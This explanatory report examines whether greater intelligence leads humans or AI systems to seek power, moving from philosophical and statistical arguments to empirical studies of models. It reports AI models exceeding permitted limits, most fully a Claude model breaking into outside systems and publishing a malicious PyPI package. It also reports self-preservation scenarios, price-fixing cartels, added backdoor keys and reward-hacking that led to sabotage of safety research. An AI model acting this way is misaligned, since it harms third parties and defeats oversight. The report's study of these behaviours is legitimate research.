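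So it matters a great deal whether any AI will ever be in such a position, and LeCun thinks none will. In a Seoul talk in October 2026, reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no system could suddenly appear and take over. If he is right about gradual progress, each AI agent would exist alongside many others, none could hope for absolute power, and we could learn little about them from Tarsney's result. But unlike the argument about horns, this one relies on machines being unable to take over, which is a poor long-term safeguard when their makers are trying to make them more capable.

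Tarsney also leaves open whether an agent that seeks power would take it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and would all defer if one of them suggested different ones. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the rest. Power becomes something to fight over when people want different things and won't defer.

Other critics want to drop the idea of instrumental convergence. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the idea has always been defined too vaguely to yield real predictions about AI. That seems too harsh, since Tarsney gives precise definitions and proves results from them, though the clearest results apply to choices that real agents seldom face.

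### Pinker and Scott Alexander

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* but stood by his view that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous. He began with the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that pursues its goal of making paperclips to the point of using human bodies as raw material.

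Only two parts of the exchange bear on intelligence and power. One is about whether intelligence is a single quantity. Pinker argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. If so, a machine could be very good at mathematics and bad at politics, and knowing that it was "more intelligent" would do little to help us predict whether it could gain power.

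In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that abilities tend to go together in other minds too. Researchers have found something like general mental ability in rats and primates. From one generation of AI to the next, the models that translate best have also been the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills. This pattern is a reason to expect that a model that is more capable in other fields will also be better at seeing how power could help it. Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the model wanting power for its own sake, which the pattern gives no reason to expect.

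The other is the kind of motive Pinker thinks his opponents have in mind. He has mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters who quoted the phrase in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* complained that he had missed the argument about instrumental goals. They had a point. Pinker's long essay that November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), opens with an ending from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write. In it, an AI that takes no pleasure in ruling people kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because the remaining humans have become "too much of an impediment" to its expansion.

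Pinker gives a better answer to stories of this kind in *Enlightenment Now*. He argues that they require an AI smart enough to outwit humanity but foolish enough to misunderstand what people wanted when they asked for paperclips. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o supports his view that such an AI would understand the request. But an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, as a con man does with his victim. Pinker himself separates intelligence from goals, so he can't assume that intelligence alone would make a machine care.

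### Do smarter people's lower crime rates give grounds for hope?

By contrast, people who score higher on intelligence tests commit fewer crimes on average, so perhaps more intelligent machines will be safer. The correlation is well supported. Thomas Frisell and colleagues reported in 2012 that, among about 700,000 Swedish men who had taken the army's tests at around 18, those with lower scores were more likely to be convicted of a violent crime later. The link was weaker when the researchers compared brothers but did not disappear, so family background explains only part of it.

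The most persuasive version of the argument is about foresight. Someone who thinks ahead can see that violence usually ends badly and find better ways to get what he wants. A capable AI might likewise see that cooperating with people works better than fighting them. Zador made a similar point about the coffee robot when he mentioned retaliation.

But if bright people avoid crime because they have good jobs to lose and know that the police may catch them, their intelligence makes them prudent, and a prudent person has reason to commit a crime when the rewards are high and the risk is low. An AI that had no job to lose and could expect to escape detection wouldn't have the same reasons to behave. Conviction records also leave out offenders who weren't caught, and brighter offenders may be harder to catch.

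The trend may not hold even at the top of the human range. For *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist J. C. Oleson surveyed more than 400 people with exceptionally high IQs, and they reported more offending than a comparison group did. They were volunteers, so the result may reflect who answers questionnaires on crime more than it reflects genius. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about extending a trend found in ordinary people to minds far outside the human range.

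A lower crime rate also doesn't necessarily mean less harm. A pickpocket may steal a hundred times a year, while an able fraudster can ruin thousands of people with one scheme. If a more capable machine misbehaved a tenth as often as a less capable one but did a hundred times as much damage each time, it would do ten times as much harm overall.

The argument from crime is also hard to reconcile with the argument from horns. If intelligence provides only the means to pursue goals, it can't produce a conscience any more than it can produce ambition. Someone who hopes that smarter machines will be kinder has to reject LeCun and Zador's premise or explain why a machine that started with bad goals would behave well once it no longer needed people's cooperation.

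## When can a correlation among people say anything about an artificial agent?

Expecting smarter machines to do less harm because smarter people commit fewer crimes means applying a pattern found in one kind of agent to another. Scientists often make this kind of inference successfully, as when toxicologists feed a chemical to rats to find out whether it causes cancer in people. But they first need grounds for thinking that rats resemble people in the respects that matter for cancer, and philosophers and statisticians have tried to specify what counts as such grounds.

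### When an analogy is worth taking seriously

Counting similarities doesn't show whether an analogy is sound. Language models and people both solve puzzles, make plans and hold conversations, but these similarities don't by themselves show that they share a desire for power, or a lack of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. Among swans, "has the same color as" obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same color gather in groups, but that is no reason to think lines of the same length do.

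Some similarities count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes life on Mars a little more plausible. But cold is an obstacle to life, so Mars was probably a better place for it 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was warmer and therefore less like Antarctica.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions for arguing from one case to another. The two cases must share observable properties, those properties must be causally linked to the one we want to infer, and the cases must not differ in anything essential to that link. Paul Bartha's later version requires a clear connection in the familiar case and some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new one.

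An argument from people to AI has trouble meeting both of Bartha's requirements. The connection among people is weak, since a correlation of 0.10 means that ability and dominance share only about 1 percent of their variation. Nobody has shown that ability causes dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Hesse's demand for a causal link too strict and gives a good counterexample. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve other ways. He knew of no cause connecting those twelve similarities with the thirteenth, but the pattern was strong, and he called for an experiment to test his prediction.

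LeCun argues from the absence of a connection, and his argument needs the same kind of support as an argument from a connection. Ability and dominance might be almost unrelated in people because of something specific to people, such as how others react to a clever person who tries to dominate them.

In *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel rejects the simplest policy for extrapolation, which is to assume that a finding carries over unless we know of a reason why it shouldn't. As Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Steel objects that this policy makes extrapolation easiest where we know least. It would then be easiest to apply findings about people to a secret AI system that nobody outside the company had examined.

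Checking instead that the same causes operate in both cases would require knowing how the new case works, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the comparison. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

His solution is to compare only the stages of the process where a difference is likely. Aflatoxins, which are poisons made by molds, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. To decide which animal was the better guide to people, they compared how the three species break the poisons down. The early stage was similar in all three. At a later stage, mice made the poisons harmless very effectively, while rats and people did not, so the rat was the better guide.

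Nobody can do this yet for ability and dominance, because psychologists haven't traced the process that links them even in people. A machine seems most likely to differ from people at the stage where an agent comes to find influence rewarding, and researchers understand little about that stage, as the conflicting hormone results show.

Researchers can test existing AI systems directly, and more cheaply than they can test people, so they hardly need human data to learn about those systems. Human data would be most useful for learning about future systems that are far more capable than anything we can test now. But today's systems are probably a better guide to future ones than people are, since developers build current and future systems in similar ways.

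### One test score in two cities

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) formulated mathematically the question of when we can use a treatment's effect in one population to calculate its effect in another. An earlier paper, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013), describes the question as whether "commonalities override differences".

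Their main example compares Los Angeles with New York, and it is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles finds that a treatment adds 2 points to younger people's health and 6 points to older people's. Half the people in Los Angeles are young, so the average gain is 4. If only a quarter of New Yorkers are young, and each age group responds as it does in Los Angeles, the average gain in New York will be:

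0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5

Now suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. In Los Angeles the skilled people are mostly older, so the treatment appears to work better for them. New Yorkers have higher scores, but if they are the same age on average and simply acquire their language skills earlier, the correct answer is still 4 and no larger. A New Yorker with a given score is then younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same score, and the response depends on age rather than skill. We can't work out the right answer from the scores alone, because we also have to know how people came by them. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion".

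An intelligence test score is like the language score in this example. A person with a high score has a human brain and has usually had years of schooling, praise and exam success. A language model may get the same score after training on large amounts of text and practice problems, so it may lack whatever tends to accompany the score in people.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw the causes of each variable as arrows in a diagram and add a marker wherever the two populations might differ. Leaving a variable unmarked means claiming that the same process produces it in both. If every variable has a marker, no finding about one population can be applied to the other. The table lists some possible causes of the weak link between ability and dominance in people, and whether a language model has anything similar.

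| Possible cause in people | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Able people succeed more often, gain confidence and take charge | Training may reward confident answers, but there is no childhood in which success builds self-esteem |
| People who find words quickly can take over a conversation | Models are fluent, but they mostly write when a user prompts them |
| Some parents are both able and ambitious, and pass on both | None, except through what people have written |
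| Clever ancestors rose in rank and had more children | None, except through what people have written |

Capability and traits such as assertiveness could also be correlated in AI models for a different reason than in people. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) notes that AI benchmarks often favor tendencies such as assertiveness and fluency. If so, more capable models might well sound more assertive. But the cause would be how developers test their models, and the size of the human correlation would not help predict the size of the correlation in AI.

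Pearl and Bareinboim's method also starts from an experiment. Nobody has raised the intelligence of randomly chosen people and then measured their dominance, so we don't have even an equivalent of the Los Angeles trial.

### An IQ of 250

If we ignore all this and extend the human trend to machines, a correlation of 0.10 implies that a machine with an IQ of 250, ten standard deviations above the human average, would be one standard deviation above average in dominance (0.10 × 10). That machine would be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, but about one person in six would be at least as dominant.

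The curve that Major found in Project Talent gives a very different answer. With values typical of the boys' original scores, 0.10 for the straight-line part and 0.07 for the bend, the machine's predicted leadership score would be:

0.10 × 10 + 0.07 × 10² = 8

Probably no one is eight standard deviations above average in any trait that follows a bell curve. For someone with an IQ of 130, the two equations predict 0.20 and 0.48, a difference a teacher would hardly notice in a pupil. For a machine with an IQ of 250, one equation predicts a modest desire for power and the other an extreme one, and we can't use data on people to determine which equation holds that far out.

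An IQ of 250 doesn't mean anything. IQ scores rank people against others of the same age, and on a bell curve only about one person in 130 billion trillion would score that high. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, so the highest IQ among them would be about 200.

A machine has no age group. We could still give it human tests and see how many people it outscores, but the result wouldn't mean what it means for a person. If a person scores high in hard mathematics, we can safely infer that they can compare two decimals. Yet language models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, according to *The persona selection model*, a long post on how language models come to behave like people. Alexander is right that abilities also correlate across language models, but that correlation describes differences between models and doesn't place them on a scale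 that describes differences between people.

### Large dogs and large animals

Large dogs tend to die younger than small dogs, but large mammal species tend to live longer than small ones. Someone who had studied only dogs might predict that a mouse would outlive an elephant. A correlation within one kind of animal can reverse when we compare different kinds, and the same can happen with agents. Here are invented scores for three people and three machines on a test that both can take, and on a perfect measure of how much they want power.

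| Agent | Test score | Wish for power (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10 | 5 |
| Person B | 20 | 6 |
| Person C | 30 | 7 |
| Machine A | 70 | 1 |
| Machine B | 80 | 2 |
| Machine C | 90 | 3 |

The correlation between test score and wish for power is 1 among the people and 1 among the machines, but -0.79 across all six agents. The machines are much more able than the people but want power much less, because something other than ability, such as their training, sets their general level of desire for power.

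We can reverse the result by adding 7 to each machine's wish for power. The correlations within each kind are still 1, but the correlation across all six agents is now 0.97, and the machines want power more than any of the people. The three people's scores are the same in both versions, so we could never learn which version we were in by studying people more carefully.

Studies of IQ also leave out the change that matters most for AI, an agent becoming more able over time. A child with an IQ of 100 at age 6 may still have an IQ of 100 at 16, although she can solve far harder problems, because the test compares her with other 16-year-olds. The correlation of 0.10 also compares people with one another, so it doesn't show whether a person comes to want power more as their abilities grow.

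### People are near equals

Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that even the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others. A high IQ doesn't change this. A brilliant woman still has only one body, has to sleep, and can't rule unless thousands of other people go along with it.

Suppose high ability raised a person's chance of seizing control of a country from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million. Trying would be foolish in either case, so bright people and everyone else would behave alike. A researcher who counted attempted coups would find no link with intelligence and learn nothing about what the same people would do if their chance of success were 1 in 2.

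A capable AI could have quite different options from a person. Its developers can run thousands of copies at once, and nobody can put it in prison. In other ways it is weaker than any adult, since it can't legally own anything and its operators can switch it off. The dominance questionnaire is based on the options people have, so a language model can agree that it would like to be a judge even though it has no prospect of becoming one.

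Tarsney's result is about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which almost nobody in these studies has had. Hereditary monarchs came closer to it than most people, and they would be a fairer sample than dictators, who had to want power badly to get it. But we have no dominance questionnaire scores for monarchs, and even an absolute monarch depended on the loyalty of his army.

Anyone who applies the reassuring findings about people to AI also needs a reason to leave out the worrying ones. In the experiments on autonomy, people wanted power less once they had control over their own lives. AI systems have almost no such control, because people decide when to run them and how to retrain them. If human psychology applied in full to AI systems, we would expect them to want power a great deal. We have no good reason to think it does, and the same is true of the finding on dominance.

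### What language models take from human writing

The best argument for some transfer is that language models learn from what people have written. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains how this could work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first trains a model to predict how documents continue, a stage called pretraining. To predict what a jealous colleague in a story will do next, the model has to capture how jealous colleagues behave, so it learns to simulate many characters. Further training, called post-training, then refines one of these characters, a helpful assistant. According to *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), this way of describing models has become central to alignment research.

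If the account is right, a model that learns one trait also picks up others associated with it. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic's explanation is that the model inferred what sort of person cheats. When the researchers explicitly asked it to cheat, cheating no longer suggested a malicious character, and Claude stopped expressing a desire for world domination. Similarly, training a model to be brilliant could make it ambitious if brilliant characters in its training text tend to be ambitious. People and machines would then share the kind of mechanism Steel looks for.

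A language model would learn any link between intelligence and the desire for power from writing, which is full of criminal masterminds and unworldly professors. The correlation of 0.10 comes from people filling in questionnaires about themselves. So if AI inherits the link from what people write, novels, films and internet forums are more relevant to AI than the psychologists' measurements.

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared how people and a language model relate personality traits to one another. They used 77 million ratings by volunteers, who had placed fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave", and calculated which traits went together across 2,000 characters. They then had a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, act out both ends of each scale, recorded its internal activity, and calculated which traits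 had similar patterns. Across 385 traits, the relationships between traits in the model correlated at 0.77 with those in people's ratings.

So this model has learned much of our shared sense of which traits go together. Geng and colleagues stress that the ratings capture people's impressions, not anyone's true disposition. The 385 traits also make 73,920 pairs, so even with an overall match of 0.77, the model could be badly off on any single pair, including intelligence and the wish for power.

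Models may also exaggerate the correlations found in people. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), language models predicted people's scores on a range of psychological scales from their scores on five broad traits. The correlations between the predicted scores had the right sign but were about 1.4 times as strong as the real ones, which would turn a correlation of 0.10 into 0.14. Models also differ in how well they reproduce human patterns. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) reports a match of 0.43 for the best of three models, compared with 0.56 between humans. The smallest model did not encode the human pattern.

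All of this concerns what models have learned about people. A novelist can know how tyrants think without being one.

#### Do models behave like the characters they describe?

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 traits. In the ratings from commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, traits went together as they do in fictional characters. The characters these models matched most closely included Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, and Janet, the all-knowing assistant in *The Good Place*. Both are very capable, and neither wants to rule anyone. If models learn from fiction how ability relates to ambition, they might learn it from stories about loyal artificial characters like these.

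A model's behavior could also come from darker stories, such as those about AI takeover. Researchers once started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". *The persona selection model* attributes this to well-known AI takeover stories, since nothing in the model's later training would plausibly have encouraged that goal. In both examples the models resembled fictional machines, which surveys of human dominance don't cover.

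How a model describes itself is also a poor guide to what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and tasks such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable changed its questionnaire answers a great deal but hardly affected how readily it gave in to a user's opinion. The largest models did somewhat better, and one matched the human direction 82 percent of the time, so newer models' self-descriptions may match their behavior more closely.

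Post-training seems to make models less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict the responses of 208,021 people in hundreds of psychological experiments. Models nearly always predicted people better before post-training than after it. For ordinary assistant training, the average decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, but if the training that makes models more useful also makes them less like people, patterns found in people should become a worse guide to AI as models improve. Anthropic has a similar doubt about its own account, because developers are making post-training longer and more intensive.

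The best evidence that text can shape a model's choices comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). They trained models from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI. Each model then answered thousands of questions about what an AI assistant would do, choosing between a safe action and a misaligned one, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown.

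| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Ordinary text plus stories and articles about misbehaving AI | 51% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% |

The added documents made up only about 1 percent of the training text. Both models then went through the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on the documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained only on ordinary text. So models can acquire dispositions from their training text, and post-training doesn't necessarily remove them. But the models were small, and the questions were multiple-choice.

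#### A test of this particular link

Tice and colleagues varied how AI characters behave. To find out whether models take over a link between ability and ambition, researchers would have to vary whether the clever characters are the ambitious ones. They could train some models on text in which clever characters seek power and dull ones don't, and others on text in which it is the other way round. Both sets of text should contain equal numbers of clever characters and equal numbers of ambitious ones, so that only the link differs. The researchers would then compare less capable and more capable models of each type on tasks where they can actually gain power. Here is what they might find, with invented figures:

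| Training text | Less capable model seeks power | More capable model seeks power | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clever characters are ambitious | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Clever characters are unambitious | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

The 10-point difference between the two rises would be due to the link in the text. The other 5 points would need another explanation, perhaps that more capable models are better at noticing when power is useful. If both types of model showed the same rise, they would not have inherited the link, even if they sounded human.

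An easier test would use the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits. Researchers can already make a model more sycophantic by strengthening one of these patterns. They could strengthen the one for intelligence and see whether the model seeks power more often. None of the studies described here ran either test, so we don't yet know whether the link between intelligence and the desire for power carries over to AI.

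### What the human evidence can rule out

Findings about people are most useful for refuting claims that something must be true. If greater intelligence always brought a greater desire for power, all very intelligent people would be more dominant than average, but the correlation is so weak that many are less dominant. The opposite claim, that high intelligence removes the desire for power, is also wrong, because some very intelligent people are among the most dominant.

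Studies of people can neither support nor refute the claim that the desire for power becomes inevitable at levels of intelligence far above the human range.

The human evidence doesn't give us a probability that a particular AI wants power. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her company's new model wants power for its own sake, and then reads that ability and dominance correlate at 0.10 in people. Psychologists would have found the same correlation whether or not the model wants power, so unless she has evidence of a shared cause, her estimate should stay at 20 percent.

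The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between making a conclusion probable and making it plausible enough to investigate. The human evidence supports LeCun's view in the second, weaker sense. It shows that people can have great ability without an unusual desire for power, so it is reasonable to ask whether developers could build a machine like that.

It doesn't limit how often such a machine would seek power as a means to something else, because the machine, like the mother who wanted a road crossing, could do that without liking power.

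## Do more capable AI systems seek power more?

More capable AI systems have not consistently sought power more or less than weaker ones. In 2022 tests, larger language models expressed more interest in resources and in keeping their goals than smaller ones did. In later tests, the trend depended on the kind of power, how developers trained the models and how researchers measured power-seeking.

The evidence covers models' stated desires, their choices in games and written scenarios, and their actions when given a computer and a job. A model can describe itself as modest and then break into a database, so self-descriptions don't settle how models act.

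### What models say they want

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write large sets of test questions, then put the questions to models of different sizes. Larger models more often gave answers that favored acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. Models with more training on human ratings also more often gave answers that favored avoiding shutdown. Those models are now four years old, and developers have since changed how they train assistants.

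Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose instead of agreeing or disagreeing. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. From many such choices, they estimated how much each model values each outcome:

chance of preferring x to y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

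Here μ is the average value the model puts on an outcome, σ² is how much that value varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. If x has an average value of 1, y has an average value of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

The researchers then scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and correlated those scores with each model's values. They measured capability with a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

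| Outcome | How models felt about it | As capability rose |
|---|---|---|
| Power that doesn't rely on force | Moderate liking | No change |
| Coercive power | Mixed | Dislike grew, though some capable models still liked it |
| A future in which their own values have changed | Mixed | Dislike grew |

Some of these trends may only reflect less noise in the larger models' answers. Small models often gave inconsistent preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, while the largest did so less than 1 percent of the time. Even if all models disliked coercive power equally, with a true correlation of -0.50, noise would weaken the measured correlation more in the small ones. If the estimated values had a reliability of 0.20 in a small model and 0.90 in a large one, the measured correlations would be -0.22 and -0.47, and the dislike would seem to double. The growing dislike of changed values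 could have the same cause. For power without force, less noise should have strengthened the measured correlation, so the true correlation may have weakened slightly even though the measured trend is flat.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value things as means to an end. They used 20 invented situations in which some starting points were more likely than others to lead to a good ending, for example 70 percent of the time rather than 20 percent. The more capable a model was, the more closely it valued starting points according to how likely they were to lead to good endings. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. Models' liking for power did not change with capability, but more capable models were better at seeing one thing as a route to another, which a model must do to seek power as a means.

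### Do human questionnaires measure the same thing in a model?

People who fill in a dominance questionnaire sum up years of dealing with other people, which a model doesn't have. Han and colleagues found that a model's answers to human questionnaires hardly predict its behavior. That might be because models' self-descriptions are inaccurate, or because human traits such as sociability are the wrong ones to ask a model about.

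In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested the second explanation by writing 300 questions about things models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, and their answers were highly consistent. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

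The average correlation between how models described themselves and how people rated them was 0.09. Ratings by people and by other AI models correlated at 0.51, so the models did differ in ways the questionnaire could have detected. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. The two scales closest to dominance did no better than the rest, with correlations of 0.10 for boldness and -0.10 for deference. Wordiness was the only trait with much agreement (0.40), and even that estimate was too imprecise to exclude zero.

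Answers to more specific questions predict models' behavior better in some conditions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models four tasks, including a card game about risk and a test of whether they give in to other people's opinions. Before each task, they asked either about broad personality traits or about what the model intended to do in that task. Answers about intentions and attitudes correlated with behavior at 0.40, similar to the figure for people, when they excluded a task on implicit bias, where they expected good intentions to backfire. The broad traits did not predict behavior.

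But when the models did the task, their earlier answers were still in the conversation. A model that has just written that it will be careful may be careful because of that sentence. When Kocielnik and colleagues asked the questions in a separate conversation, the correlation fell sharply for most models, and most of all for giving in to others. Giving the models a persona made their self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but did not make their behavior match those descriptions.

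Neither study included a scale for wanting power. But if a model's description of its own caution is such a poor guide to how cautious it is, we have no reason to trust a dominance score from the same kind of questionnaire, and comparing that score with a person's would be meaningless.

### Choices in games and written scenarios

The best-known game test is MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It uses 134 text adventures in which the player reads a scene and picks what to do next. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the benchmark scores power by adding up a character's physical energy, money, influence on other people's well-being and influence on social standing. Pan and colleagues found that agents trained to win as many points as possible tended to gain power and behave unethically, but that they could steer agents toward better behavior.

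Like the scoring of people's stories about pictures, the game score doesn't distinguish between seeking power for its own sake and seeking it for another purpose. A player who raises money to ransom a friend gets credit for power, just as a miser does. And if a game rewards power, an agent may score higher on power simply because it plays better.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) came closer to separating the effects of capability from those of training. The study used 76 written scenarios designed to prompt a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself or gain access it shouldn't have. It compared two sizes of Qwen3, each in three versions: a base version trained only to predict text, an "instruct" version trained further to follow instructions, and a "thinking" version trained further for long reasoning. Every scenario ended with a short instruction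 that either encouraged or forbade such behavior.

| Model | Power-seeking answers when encouraged | When forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Small, base | 66% | 24% |
| Small, instruct | 72% | 4% |
| Small, thinking | 82% | 10% |
| Large, base | 60% | 25% |
| Large, instruct | 82% | 3% |
| Large, thinking | 73% | 4% |

The closing instruction changed the results by 35 to 79 percentage points, and training to follow instructions changed them by about 20 points when the instruction forbade power-seeking. Model size mattered much less. The drop from 4 to 3 percent in the instruct models was a difference of one answer. Reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for success at tasks), had no consistent effect. The thinking model gave more power-seeking answers than the instruct model in three of four comparisons and fewer in the other.

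Every scenario ended with an instruction, so the study can't show what these models would do by default. The models also only wrote about what they would do.

Neuronfeed reports that in business simulations by the firm Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier, less capable Claude Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so that it could control prices. With only 12 runs each, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to form cartels. Anthropic has noted that Fable 5 had earlier described price-fixing as unethical, so its stated view would have been a poor guide to how it acted in the simulations.

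### Power-seeking on the job

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer inside a sealed test environment and gave them ten jobs in a row. One job was to allow remote logins only with a digital key. A model that also added its own key so it could get back in later would count as seeking power, because the job didn't require it. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each model's commands and stated reasons and flagged suspicious cases.

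The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 jobs. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these flags, leaving 40 (1.4 percent). Warning models that the researchers would terminate them for poor results did not raise the rate of flagged jobs (1 percent with only the warning, 2 percent with no added pressure). When the researchers explicitly told a model to gain privileges and resist termination, the judge flagged every run, so it could at least detect blatant cases.

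Nearly half of the 51 flagged jobs came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge. It often finished a job and started the next one on the list without waiting for instructions, guessing what to do from the job's name. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination rather than strategy. The same behavior in an office worker might seem overeager, but it would hardly suggest a desire for power.

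These are the five models for which *SysAdmin* describes completion rates:

| Model | Jobs completed, across conditions | Estimated power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75–81% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57–75% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–44% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 31–43% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20–38% | 0.3% |

The two models that completed the most jobs also had the highest estimated rates, but the judge flagged only eight of GPT-5.2's 400 jobs and six of Opus 4.6's. The researchers would have needed about 2,300 jobs per model to reliably tell a true rate of 2 percent from one of 1 percent.

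Difficulty had a clearer effect. The judge flagged 8.7 percent of jobs that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1 percent of those that took five or fewer. A more capable model could therefore seek power less, because it finishes before obstacles get in its way, or more, because it keeps trying. Grok 4 Fast was never flagged, partly because it gave up on hard jobs after four or five attempts.

Some behavior that looked like power-seeking had another explanation. When Azarm and colleagues sent models a valid security alert with instructions to abandon their work, Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70 percent of the time because it treated the alert as an attacker's trick. The researchers counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. Opus 4.6 also went back and repaired earlier failures when its pass rate fell below the level at which it would be terminated. This reason appeared openly in its output,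 and the repairs were useful work.

Developers' own tests of newer models show no steady trend between capability and power-seeking. OpenAI tested whether models given a hard or impossible task would go beyond the systems they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. But in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions up to 12 percent of the time when it was unclear whether the internet was off limits.

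Anthropic's reports on its models show no consistent link between capability and alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior fits its developer's intentions. Its Sonnet models are less capable than its Opus models, and its Mythos models are the most capable. Sonnet 5 was less aligned than the more capable models, but Anthropic rated Mythos 5 about equal to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic then called Opus 5, rather than a Mythos model, its most aligned model to date. The later Mythos 5.1 regressed slightly on misaligned behavior. These scores also cover many faults besides power-seeking, such as deceiving users.

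### Breaking into real systems to finish an exercise

The most serious evidence about real behavior comes from accidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic investigated four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must retrieve a secret piece of data, the flag, from a target machine. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a configuration error.

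Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers get their software. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

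Money, accounts and other people's passwords are small forms of power, and Mythos 5 went after each because the previous step required it. This is what we would expect from the argument from instrumental convergence. But the assignment was to break into a computer, so we may learn little from these cases about how a model would behave on an ordinary task, such as planning a holiday.

Anthropic found two faults in the models' behavior, recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to finish a task) and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, although fresh copies of the model shown only the same evidence were much more likely to recognize a real system. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

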